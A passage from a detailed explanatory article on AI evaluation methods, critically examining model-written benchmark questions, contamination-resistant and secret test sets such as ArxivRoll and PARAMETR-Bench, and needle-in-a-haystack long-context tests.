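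A baseline can also help show whether language models use the shortcut. Pacchiardi and colleagues divided each benchmark into questions that their simple classifier got right and questions that it got wrong. A language model that relies on the same cues should do better on the questions the classifier got right. They found moderate evidence of this for models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Writer, although those questions might simply have been easier. Doing the same with CLadder and the random forest would test the explanation that Clarke and colleagues favour more directly. An evaluator could make the test stricter by writing pairs of equally difficult questions, one where comparing two numbers gives the right answer and one where it doesn't.

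## Test questions written by language models: YourBench and the DROP and CondaQA comparison

A small set of rules produced all of CLadder's questions, so simple models could learn to answer many of them. A language model can write more varied questions about almost any document, such as a hospital's drug guidelines or a town's parking rules. But the model may get the answers wrong, so evaluators need a way to check them. Its questions may also be too easy, or may rank models differently than human-written questions do.

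### How YourBench turns documents into questions

*YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source tool that builds a test from any documents the user supplies. It works in five steps:

1. It converts the documents to text with simple formatting, and a language model summarises each one.
2. It splits each document into passages that make sense as units.
3. Several language models read a passage along with the summary. Each writes questions, answers, and quotations from the passage to support the answers.
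4. A program compares the quotations with the passage and discards questions whose quotations don't match it.
5. Another program groups questions with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group.

The summary provides context that a passage may lack, such as when the passage is only a table of fees. Models from several developers write the questions because each model's questions tend to cover different things.

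In the fourth step, the program finds the stretch of the passage that best fits each quotation and calculates:

match = 2M / (|c| + |s|)

Here |c| is the length of the quotation, |s| is the length of the stretch, and M is the length of the block of text they share. If the quotation and the stretch are each 100 characters long and share a block of 90, the match is 180/200 = 0.9. A question stays in the test if the average match of its quotations is above 0.85.

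This check catches invented quotations, but it doesn't test whether a quotation supports the answer. Suppose a town's rules include the sentence "Only a vehicle's registered keeper may appeal a parking fine." A model could quote that sentence exactly, give "the driver" as the answer, and pass the check.

Twenty trained annotators assessed about 2,000 of the questions that remained after filtering, written by 26 models. They judged about 85% to be valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, 96%, but scored lowest for variety. Qwen2.5-32B scored highest for variety, and 81% of its questions were valid.

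### The copy of MMLU

YourBench's developers tested the tool by using it to imitate MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. They gave it a few Wikipedia pages on each of seven subjects, and it wrote new questions for less than $2 per subject. Eight models from the Llama and Qwen families then answered both the original and the new questions.

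Testing eight models on seven subjects gave 56 pairs of original and new scores. The correlation across these pairs was only 0.38, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. But when the researchers averaged each model's scores over the seven subjects, the correlation was 0.96, and the models ranked in the same order on both tests.

Scores from two of the subjects show how both results can be true.

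| Model | Social science, MMLU | Social science, new | Anatomy, MMLU | Anatomy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.2% | 34.2% | 44.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.1% | 48.6% | 56.3% | 75.7% |
| Qwen1 72B | 90.6% | 50.4% | 72.6% | 78.6% |

Within each subject, these three models rank in the same order on the new questions as on MMLU. But the new social science questions were much harder than MMLU's, while the new anatomy questions were easier. So Llama 2 70B scored high on the original social science questions and low on the new ones, and the reverse in anatomy. Such reversals weaken the correlation across all 56 results. They don't affect the averages in the same way, because every model was tested on the same seven subjects and faced the same changes in difficulty.

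A user could therefore learn from the new anatomy test which model is probably better at anatomy, but not what score it would get on MMLU. The table also contradicts the claim in *YourBench* that its questions are consistently harder. In virology, too, seven of the eight models did better on the new questions than on the originals. Even the strongest models got only about half of the new social science questions right. Those questions might be difficult, or many might have faulty answers, so someone should check them by hand.

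The correlation of 0.96 is based on only eight models. Eight models can be ranked in 40,320 ways, so their identical order on both tests is very unlikely to be luck. But these models differ widely, with scores on MMLU's astronomy questions ranging from 44% to 93%, and almost any reasonable test of knowledge would get their order roughly right. Separating similar models is harder. Averaged over the seven subjects, Qwen1 72B beat Qwen2.5 7B by 2.7 points on MMLU but by only 0.2 on the new questions. Each average on the new questions has a standard error of about one point, so another batch of questions could easily have reversed the two models.

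### When the questions are too easy

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) compared generated questions with human-written ones on a larger scale. They took 100 passages from each of 12 question datasets. A language model picked out topics in each passage and wrote one question about each topic. The tested models had to answer without seeing the passage.

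Many of the human questions, such as "What day was the game played on?", made no sense without the passage. The researchers had Llama 4 Maverick reword them and add three wrong options to most of them. The reworded version of this example named Super Bowl 50 and its stadium. The human questions were therefore partly model-written, which may have made the two sets more alike.

The correlation between models' accuracy on the generated and human questions was 0.74 when an ensemble of five language models wrote the generated questions, and 0.28 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote them alone. GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%, leaving little difference between their scores.

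The likely cause is the length of the questions. The prompt told each question-writing model to include everything a reader would need to understand the question, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote very long ones. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that the extra detail helps the model being tested recall the answer. Even Llama 3.3 70B, a stronger question writer, produced a question that repeated almost all of a sentence about the defence of a French fortress and left out only the year.

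Using several models to write the questions protects against one that writes badly, but Llama 4 Maverick did better alone, reaching 0.82. It had also reworded the human questions, which could have given it an advantage, though the researchers report that the results hardly changed when other models did the rewording. The question format mattered more than they suggest. When models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, the correlation between their ranking on the ensemble's questions and their ranking on the human questions fell from 0.91 to 0.61, although the researchers say that none of their findings change.

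Majurski and Matuszek also imitated six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using free textbooks. The correlation was 0.78. Of the 120 questions they checked by hand, 111 were well formed and had correct answers. One of the faulty questions asked how "the text" described the protective films on copper and steel, although the model taking the test was not given any text. They say the method is not yet suitable for testing the most capable models.

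### Writing new questions for DROP and CondaQA

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used a language model to write questions for two demanding reading tests, DROP and CondaQA, whose original questions were written by people. Both tests use Wikipedia passages. DROP questions require a calculation or comparison. For example, one passage lists auction prices for paintings by Jean-Michel Basquiat, and the question is how much more one sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards.

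Each test also has edited versions of its items, to catch models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. In CondaQA, one edit of a passage rewords the negation, another changes what it applies to (the guitar burns and only the car survives), and the third removes it. DROP's edits include questions with an extra step, such as how much more a painting sold for in 2016 than the other two combined.

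The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model when they began. For each promising prompt, one researcher judged 16 outputs against the original guidelines, then at least 100 from the best prompt. They started with the instructions given to the original human writers, but these produced few valid questions. New prompts written from scratch also did badly at first, with 37.5% of questions valid for CondaQA and 25% for DROP.

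The CondaQA prompt told the model to identify what the passage negated, remove the negation, think about what would follow, and then write a question. Validity improved further when the model wrote eight questions per passage and the researchers kept the first to pass a series of checks, each a separate request to a language model. For DROP, listing nine types of calculation and asking for a question of each type also helped, but a similar list for CondaQA made its questions much worse.

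In the final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. The same DROP prompt had scored 16 out of 16 in the small trial. A prompt that succeeds 88.7% of the time would get a perfect score in about 15% of such trials, so anyone who tries many prompts on 16 examples is likely to choose one that looks better than it is. The model was good at rewording or removing a negation, less good at changing what the negation applied to, and poor at adding a step to a DROP question.

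### What 16 researchers thought of the items

Gill and colleagues then recruited 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students and asked them to imagine they were designing a benchmark. The participants saw a human-written item and a generated one in random order, chose the one that better met the guidelines, and said whether each item was valid.

| Type of item | Generated, judged valid | Human-written, judged valid |
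|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| CondaQA, negation reworded | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| CondaQA, negation applied to something else | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| CondaQA, negation removed | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| DROP questions | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| DROP, step added | 78.1% | 84.4% |

The generated items did better in four of the six rows. But each row compares only 31 or 32 pairs, so the differences are only one to four items. The study is stronger evidence that experts found the generated and human-written items about equally valid than that they found the generated ones more valid.

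The preferences were similarly close for CondaQA questions. The researchers preferred the generated question in 35.5% of pairs and the human one in 32.3%, and called the rest ties. For DROP questions with an added step, they preferred the human version in 34.4% of pairs and the generated one in 18.8%. Gill and colleagues think the generated items did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines closely, while human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely and added their own flourishes.

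### Easier questions and a different ranking

To compare difficulty, the researchers kept only generated items that one of them had judged valid and that at least two of three paid annotators had answered the same way. They then ran five models on the generated and human-written versions of each test.

In both tests, all five models scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. On CondaQA, GPT-4o rose from 69.8% to 84.1%, which moved it from last place to first. Llama 3.3 70B fell from first to third, although its score rose slightly, from 81.0% to 81.4%. On DROP, GPT-4o's score rose from 61.7 to 84.8 out of 100, but the ranking of the five models did not change.

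A stricter measure gives credit for a CondaQA question only if the model answers it correctly for the original passage and all three edits. GPT-4o improved from 37.2% to 47.7% on this measure, and two other OpenAI models also improved. Llama was the main exception, falling from 51.2% to 36.4%, and Qwen2.5 72B fell slightly, from 39.5% to 38.6%.

Each of these comparisons uses 44 to 66 generated questions. On the stricter measure, Llama's fall is less than one and a half standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The changes in the CondaQA ranking are also uncertain, since fewer than eight points separated the first model from the last on 59 generated questions. The general rise in scores is more convincing because it appeared in every model on both tests. However, the researchers don't say whether they applied the same agreement check to the human questions. If they removed ambiguous questions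 only from the generated set, that set would be easier.

The human-written DROP sample was also unusually hard. When Gill and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 other DROP questions, it scored 83.1, almost the same as on the generated ones. They tried to find out why the first sample was harder but could not. The generated questions were therefore easier than that sample, but perhaps no easier than DROP as a whole.

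In an earlier study, *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) also found that generated questions were easier. They had 11 open models write items in the style of COPA, in which the reader picks the more plausible cause or result of an event. Only 10% to 46% of each model's items were valid. In one invalid item, a man stubs his toe and the options are that he flinched or winced. On the valid items, every model but one scored about 1 to 11 points higher than on the original COPA.

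Human writers' embellishments may help make their questions hard. Human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, and generated ones averaged 18. One human-written question asks whether a college president's estate would be earning noticeable royalties from his song today if he had copyrighted it. To answer, a model has to combine the passage's details about the song with some idea of how royalties work. A reviewer who checks only whether questions follow the guidelines won't notice that the generated set lacks such questions. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2024, and newer models may write harder questions, but evaluators would have to measure the difficulty to find out.

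### Models that answer their own questions

A model may have an advantage on questions it wrote, a bias known as self-preference. It is likely to choose familiar facts and wording. And if it misreads the source, the answer key will contain its error.

Suppose a model writes 100 questions and records the wrong answer for eight of them in the answer key. It and an equally good model then take the test, and each correctly answers 80% of the other 92 questions, or about 74. On the eight questions with wrong answers in the key, the first model repeats six of its mistakes and gets credit for them, while the second makes only one of the same mistakes. The first model scores 80 and the second scores 75.

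A 2024 study by Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad reported inflated scores when the same model wrote and took a test. Gill and colleagues cite this study, but their own results show little sign of the effect. GPT-4-Turbo wrote their questions, yet it came fourth of five models on the generated CondaQA questions and scored only 3 points higher on them than on the human-written ones. Roemmele and Gordon also found no consistent advantage for models answering their own items. Llama 2 70B scored 98.6% on its own valid items and 100% on those of five other models.

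In both studies, people had confirmed the answers, so the models that wrote the questions could not get credit for repeating their own mistakes. Self-preference is probably a bigger problem when nobody checks the answers. YourBench uses several models as writers, which reduces any one model's advantage, but a model from a family that wrote many of the questions could still benefit.

### Checking answers by running code

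*InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates Python problems, whose solutions a computer can run, to avoid relying on a model's judgement of its own answers. GPT-4o starts from existing problems in MBPP or from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and writes easier, similar and harder versions or combines two into one. It then writes a solution and tests. A program runs them and returns any errors, and GPT-4o revises its work until the solution passes or it runs out of attempts. Problems that never pass are left out of the benchmark.

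Garg and colleagues checked 100 problems by hand from each of six generated sets and found that 96% to 98% had correct solutions and tests that fitted the problem. To reach this accuracy, they discarded most of the harder material. In one set based on LeetCode, they kept only 163 of 997 problems. They kept only problems that GPT-4o could solve, which they accept favours those with short chains of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 31.1% of the original LeetCode problems and 42.3% of the new ones in that set. It solved 70.9% of the original MBPP problems and between 56.6% and 74.7% of those in the four sets based on MBPP, so the new problems were not always harder.

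Running the code shows that the solution and the tests agree, but because the same model wrote both, they may share an assumption that isn't in the problem. In one published example, a function must rotate a list by a given number of steps while "ensuring" that no three neighbouring numbers add up to more than a limit. The problem doesn't specify what the function should do if the rotated list breaks the limit. GPT-4o could write a solution that returns an empty list and a test that expects one, and another model's equally sensible solution would then fail the test.

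To reduce this problem, GPT-4o revises each description to add missing details. This raised most models' scores by 5 to 15 points, which suggests that unclear wording had caused many of the earlier failures.

### Ranking models without an answer key

Most real tasks have no program that can check the answer. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) uses language models for every part of the test, so a user only has to describe the task in a sentence. A teacher model lists features that should vary across the questions, then writes the questions and a marking scheme. The candidate models answer, and a panel of models from different companies marks their answers.

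For questions about drug interactions, the teacher chose to vary the severity of the interaction, its mechanism and the type of patient. The questions therefore cover rare cases as well as common ones, but random combinations can be absurd. One question, which Apartsin and Aperstein present as realistic, is about a pregnant woman who is taking oral contraceptives.

CoEval can weight both questions and judges when it calculates a model's score:

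score(m) = Σᵢ dᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ sₘᵢⱼ

Here sₘᵢⱼ is the mark that judge j gives model m on question i. The weight dᵢ is larger for questions on which the models' marks differ more, and wⱼ is larger for judges that agree more with the rest of the panel. A question that every model answers well therefore has little effect, and so does a judge that marks at random. But the models' marks can also differ because a question is ambiguous, and that question would still get a large weight. Agreement between judges suggests they are reliable only if they make different mistakes. When the researchers added five bad judges with the same bias to four good ones, the bad judges became the majority and the ranking was reversed.

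In a test with 13 models, weighting raised the correlation between CoEval's ranking and the true ranking from 0.88 to 0.95. The questions came from public science benchmarks with known answers, so the result is evidence that the panel can mark answers. It doesn't show whether the teacher can write questions that rank models correctly.

Apartsin and Aperstein also generated 25 questions in each of four fields and tested six models on them. Three models each came first in at least one field, and they conclude that a general leaderboard would mislead most users. This is plausible, but they had no independent measure of which model was best in each field. When they repeatedly resampled the 25 code explanation questions at random, the original winner came first in only 60% of the samples.

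CoEval can exclude judges from the same company as the model they are marking, to guard against self-preference. In the drug, clinical and legal tests, the researchers found no consistent sign that judges favoured models from their own family. The safeguard doesn't cover the teacher, so a model may still answer questions that it or a closely related model wrote.

### Why new wording is weak proof of freshness

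Apartsin and Aperstein also claim that their questions are free of contamination. They compared 400 generated items with 491 items from five public benchmarks and found no shared sequence of 13 words. This rules out long passages copied from those 491 items, but a model's training data contains trillions of words, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test for overlap with all of it.

The test also misses most paraphrases. It detects only exact matches of 13 consecutive words, so changing one word in every dozen is enough to hide a copy. It can't detect even an exact copy of a question with fewer than 13 words, such as "What day was the game played on?"

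Gill and colleagues compared 50 of their generated DROP questions with the human-written questions about the same passages and found that nine were rewordings of existing ones. They found none among the CondaQA questions. This may be partly because DROP has up to 70 human-written questions per passage, so a new question is more likely to resemble one of them.

Comparing meanings would catch more of these. Garg and colleagues represent each problem as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measure how far the new problems are from the originals. This shows that the new problems differ from the originals, but not from everything a model has trained on. The researchers say their work doesn't directly address contamination.

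Training on similar questions can raise a model's score even on questions that no model has seen. Apartsin and Aperstein trained a small Qwen model to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on those and 74% on 100 fresh questions, while GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5% on the public questions and 81% on the fresh ones. The fresh questions ranked the two models correctly, as intended. But the small model had scored only 53% on them before the training, so practice on the public questions had raised its score by 21 points. New wording does not remove such a gain. Documents published after a model's training ended are a better source of new content, and YourBench collected 7,368 of them for this reason.

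## Keeping items unseen: new papers, secret sets and random seeds

Text published after a model's training ended is new to that model, but developers may include it in the next model's training data. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, describe ArxivRoll, a test that uses each set of items once and replaces it every six months. Other evaluators keep a test set secret permanently, or publish a generator and keep only the random seeds secret.

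### How ArxivRoll turns papers into questions

ArxivRoll takes its text from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The first edition used papers from April to September 2024 in eight fields, including physics, biology and economics. A program picks a random passage of at least 80 words, avoids passages full of formulas or tables, and makes one of three kinds of question:

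- **Ordering.** The program cuts the passage into four parts and shuffles them. The model chooses the right order from four options.
- **Fill-in.** The program removes several sentences. The model chooses from four options that assign the sentences to the gaps.
- **Continuation.** The program removes the last sentence. The model has to pick it out from among three other sentences in the same paper that use similar words.

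The published example of an ordering question uses a description of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. One part introduces a stack of six layers, each with two sub-layers, and another explains what the sub-layers are. The third part begins with "That is" and the fourth refers back to "these residual connections". Someone who knew nothing about neural networks could work out much of the order from those phrases.

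The answers come from the papers, so nobody has to write an answer key, but two annotators checked the items for poor ones. The researchers also built the computer science set 32 times from the same papers, using different seeds. Llama 3 8B's accuracy varied by about 2.5 points across these versions, with a standard deviation below one point, so the program's random choices have little effect on the score.

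The design imitates the one-time pad, an encryption method that uses each secret key only once. The evaluators keep each set of items private until they have tested the models, then publish it and mark it as expired. Outsiders can then inspect the items and repeat the measurement. A model trained on the expired items may get better at this type of question, but it won't have seen the next set.

However, the papers are public from the start, and each contains its sentences in the right order. The results for the 2024 edition include Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in 2025, when the papers had been online for months. Its training data may have included the papers even though the questions were secret.

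### What the rugged scores estimate

ArxivRoll also tries to estimate how far public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. It compares a model's accuracy on a public test, such as MMLU's questions in one field, with its accuracy on ArxivRoll's items in the same field. For one pair of tests, the "rugged score" is:

RS = 2(P − A) / (P + A)

The score is the gap between accuracy on the public test (P) and accuracy on ArxivRoll (A), divided by their average. A model with 80% on the public test and 40% on ArxivRoll gets 0.67. The full version averages this score over the fields and adds a similar term for tests without a counterpart.

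Liang and colleagues list rugged scores for 14 models, ranging from 0.48 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.41 for Qwen2.5-72B. They interpret a high score as a sign that public results overstate the model's ability. But ArxivRoll and MMLU contain different kinds of question, so a positive score could simply mean that ArxivRoll is harder. The same problem affected BeyondBench's comparison with older benchmarks.

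The rugged score also rises when a model answers in the wrong format. On the 2024 continuation questions, Qwen2.5-72B averaged about 5% across the eight fields, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 37%. Guessing would give 25%, so the larger model probably wrote its answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept. A model that scored 77% on a public test and 13% on ArxivRoll would have a rugged score of 1.42. If correct formatting raised the 13% to 35%, the rugged score would fall to 0.75, even though the amount of contamination had not changed.

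A second rugged score measures how much a model's ArxivRoll results vary between fields. A large variation is meant to show that developers trained the model heavily in some fields and neglected others. The listed values run from 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, but many single-field results have standard errors of around a point, so much of this variation could be noise.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

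The 2025 edition has 1,107 items and the 2026 edition has 1,121, built in the same way from newer papers. Both are small to limit the cost of testing commercial models. The main score excludes empty replies, so that a failed connection doesn't count against a model, but counts replies in the wrong format as errors.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 38 models on the 2025 edition, at 44.3%, followed by four Claude models at 41.2% to 43.1%. Each of these scores has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the order of the top five could easily be due to chance. Half of the 38 models scored below 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.2% and DeepSeek-R1 scored zero, although neither gave any empty replies.

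The table gives the overall scores of four models and their averages over the eight fields for each kind of question.

| Model | Ordering | Fill-in | Continuation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 28% | 56% | 44.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 28% | 56% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 56% | 4% | 64% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 17% | 47% | 36.2% |

Claude Opus 4 had the best averages on ordering and continuation but got almost every fill-in question wrong. Random guessing on the fill-in questions would have brought its overall score to about 49%, enough for first place. So the ranking depends heavily on something other than how well the models understood the papers.

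One likely cause is a limit on reply length. In the original experiments, models could write at most 50 tokens, and a model that explains its reasoning first would usually reach that limit before answering. If the 2025 edition had the same limit, this would account for the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

The fill-in questions may have a fault of their own, since no model averaged more than about 28% on them. The instructions to the models mention three missing sentences, but according to its description, the generator removes four. Checking the expired items by hand could settle this.

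### What reassembling a paper measures

Few people ask an assistant to put a shuffled paragraph back in order. The ability might help with related work, such as finding a misplaced paragraph in a draft report. But someone who asks whether a drug trial supports its conclusion needs the model to judge the evidence, which an ordering question doesn't require. Continuation questions resemble the pretraining task of predicting what comes next in a text. The original next sentence may also be only one of several that would fit.

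Liang and colleagues report no human scores, so the best model's 44% is hard to interpret. It would reveal a real weakness if experts got 95% of the items right, but if they got only 60%, many of the items probably have no clear answer.

The researchers compared ArxivRoll's rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people send a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.76 for ordering, 0.73 for continuation and 0.61 for fill-in. This is useful evidence because the voters ask their own questions. But the researchers don't say which models they included, so the agreement may only reflect wide differences in ability, as with YourBench's copy of MMLU. Some of it may also come from skill at following format instructions, which helps a model on both.

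### Whether secret test sets last longer

A secret test might stay useful for longer than a public one, because developers can't train on questions they have never had access to. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference among 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. They call it stagnated when the best models score about the same but well below that maximum.

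They measure saturation from the scores of the top five models:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means the test can't separate the models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R was about 0.3 and the index was 0.92.

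That standard error is larger than usual because Akhtar and colleagues count only the square root of the number of items, which makes 500 items count as about 22. They do this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If all 500 items counted, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index about 0.14, which would move MATH-500 from their highest category of saturation to their second lowest. Counting every item hardly changes which of the 60 benchmarks look most saturated, but only 18% of the 60 stay in the same category. Their finding that 29 of the 60 are highly saturated therefore depends a lot on using the square root.

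The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, or between benchmarks that use templates and those that don't. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and number of items, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but most are recent.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a large difference between private and public ones. If two of the four were saturated, for example, a 95% interval for their true saturation rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The study also compares the benchmarks at a single point in time, so it doesn't directly measure how fast each one became saturated.

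Saturation is also different from contamination. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to avoid leaks, yet its top five models scored within 1.1 points of each other at around 79%, giving a saturation index of 0.99. Fresh questions can't separate equally good models. Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated. If one of five similar developers trained on the test set, its model would score higher than the others and the gap between first and fifth would grow. The result is therefore modest evidence that secrecy alone won't keep a test useful for ranking the best models, not that secrecy fails to prevent leaks. One possible reason is that developers can practise on similar problems without having the secret ones.

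### A public generator with private seeds

PARAMETR-Bench, which a particle physicist released in 2026, has a public generator, but some of its seeds are secret. Its four main tasks imitate scientific analysis. In one, the model uses simulated measurements of galaxies to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. The generator draws a new expansion rate each time, from a range centred away from the real value, so a model can't succeed by recalling the textbook figure. The model works in an isolated environment and can run Python and view images for up to ten turns.

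A fair score for a long analysis has to give credit for each step. When the data change with every seed, the scoring rules must change too, so PARAMETR-Bench uses templates for both the tasks and the rules. One rule template is for checking whether the model found the right redshift for a galaxy, meaning how far the galaxy's light has stretched towards longer wavelengths. The generator fills in the galaxy's name and the correct value from the data it used to build the task. For one galaxy the value is 0.02978, and the rule accepts anything between 0.02928 and 0.03028. A language model then marks each rule as passed or failed. The rules always match the data, but a mistake in the generator would affect both the task and the rules, so the scoring would not reveal it.

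The project also includes a contamination experiment with four published seeds and four withheld ones. Its developer has posted the data from the published seeds online to maximize the chance that crawlers collect it. If a future model does clearly better on the published seeds than on the withheld ones, it has probably trained on that data. There are no results yet because the experiment depends on models trained after the release. The developer tested four models in May 2026 as a baseline and plans to repeat the comparison after about a year.

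The experiment is small, with four seeds and four tasks giving 16 problems in each set. A run involves about 1,900 scoring rules, but these are not independent, because a model that misreads an image early will fail many of the later steps. If a model's scores on single problems have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between the two sets is 20 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 7 points, so only a gap of more than about 14 points would be distinguishable from chance.

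This comparison can detect whether a model has memorised problems, but not whether it has learned the generator's patterns, as simple models did with CLadder. A model that had learned those patterns would do better on both sets of seeds.

### Items that models can answer but not learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing test items in a form that is useless for training. The idea relies on a difference between how a Transformer learns from a text and how it answers a question.

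When a Transformer processes a question, each layer computes and stores two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values. The model can then generate an answer from these stored numbers without the text. But training requires the tokens themselves, because the model learns by predicting each one from those before it. An evaluator could therefore publish the keys and values without the question.

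The test would work like this:

1. The benchmark's owner runs each question through a widely used model, called the anchor. The owner publishes the keys and values, the last token's state just before the final layer, and the correct answer in plain text.
2. An evaluator works out how to convert the anchor's internal numbers into those of the model under test. The same conversion can serve for every benchmark that uses that anchor.
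3. The model under test continues from the converted numbers, and the evaluator compares its output with the correct answer.

The paper argues for this approach but reports no experiment that tests a model this way. The conversion is the least certain step. Other researchers have joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance, which suggests that conversion is possible. But errors could build up over a long answer, and an evaluator could not tell whether the model or the conversion caused a low score.

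Someone might also recover the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct text from stored keys and values, and report that these are much less effective on newer models, in which several parts of the attention mechanism share the same keys. But an easier method may exist. In the first layer of many Transformers, a token's key depends only on the token and its position, so anyone with a copy of the anchor model could calculate the key for every token in its vocabulary and find the match. The researchers suggest adding noise, scrambling the numbers or keeping the anchor private. A private anchor would block this lookup, but evaluators would then depend on its owner to convert the items for each new model.

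The files are also large. Llama 2 7B's keys and values for 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, although the researchers estimate that compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes. The method works only for Transformers, and it suits single questions better than conversations or agent tasks, where the model's next input depends on its previous output.

### Who can check a hidden test

Hiding the items makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. Of the 60 benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study, 40 had documented problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or signs of contamination. OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks and the tests. If a secret benchmark marks a correct answer as wrong, the developer sees only a lower score and can't tell which question caused it.

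Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking a hidden dataset by running the anchor on both the original and the converted questions. This would show whether the conversion had changed the model's answers, but it would not catch wrong answers in the key. They also want owners to publish a sample of the questions in plain text. The sample would help outsiders judge the general quality of the questions, but it would miss most individual errors and give developers examples to train on.

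Secrecy also requires trust in whoever runs the test. Liang and colleagues point out that a developer might bribe the organisers for a better rank or a copy of the questions. Even honest organisers usually have to send every question to the developer's servers, because commercial developers rarely hand over their models. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but its staff could save the questions and work out the answers, so the test may no longer be secret when the company's next model takes it. For example, if a hospital sends the same 200 private questions to a provider every year, it can be sure they were unseen only the first time, unless the provider has agreed not to keep them.

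One alternative is to run the model on the questions in a secure computing system, so that neither side sees what the other has supplied. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a system, TRUCE, that offers this option and also includes a dataset audit. Both sides still have to agree to use it, and Al-Lawati and colleagues consider the cost of private testing a barrier for open-source developers.

ArxivRoll avoids part of this problem by publishing its items late. A provider that saves the questions gains little, since the next edition will use different ones. Outsiders can look for errors once the set has expired, but by then people may already have relied on the ranking. Replacing the items also makes progress harder to track, because a higher score in 2026 than in 2025 could mean that the models had improved or that the new passages were easier. Evaluators could check which by running the same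 few older models on every edition. If those models' scores also rose, the new items were probably easier.

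## Hidden facts in long documents: from needle tests to RULER and HELMET

An evaluator can also create a new test item by inventing a fact, hiding it in a long document and asking a model to find it. Developers use such tests to support claims about a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Context windows have grown from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to 1 million in DeepSeek-V4, according to *GraphNIAH* (2026). But people who give a model a whole novel or court file usually want a summary, or answers that draw on several parts of the text. In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that find hidden facts also do these tasks well.

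### One made-up fact in a long text

*Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023), a short program, is the best-known test of whether a model can find a fact hidden in a long document. It puts one sentence (the needle) into a long text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it. It repeats this with texts of different lengths and with the needle at different depths, from 0% (the start of the text) to 100% (the end).

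*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the needle "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" and a haystack of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The question at the end asks for the magic number for long-context. The label and the number are arbitrary, so a program can produce as many of these items as needed.

Making up the fact also stops a model from answering from memory. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that when a test uses real people and events, an evaluator can't tell whether the model found the answer in the document or already knew it.

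The results form a grid of length against depth. This small one has made-up results:

| Depth of the needle | 1,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | found | found | found | found |
| 25% | found | found | found | missed |
| 50% | found | found | found | missed |
| 75% | found | found | found | found |
| 100% | found | found | found | found |

Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show a similar pattern for GPT-4 in November 2023. The test used 15 text lengths and 15 needle depths, and in long texts GPT-4 began to miss needles placed 10% to 50% of the way through. The Claude 2.1 test used 35 lengths and 35 depths, with texts of up to 200,000 tokens, and the model's accuracy fell steadily as the text got longer.

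### Why the test became easy

By 2024 most leading models passed the needle test. Yen and colleagues gave six of them texts of 128,000 tokens, and five found the needle every time. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the needle is easier to retrieve because it is out of place, like a sentence about magic numbers in an essay about start-ups. The question also repeats the needle's words, so a model can find the matching phrase without understanding the text around it.

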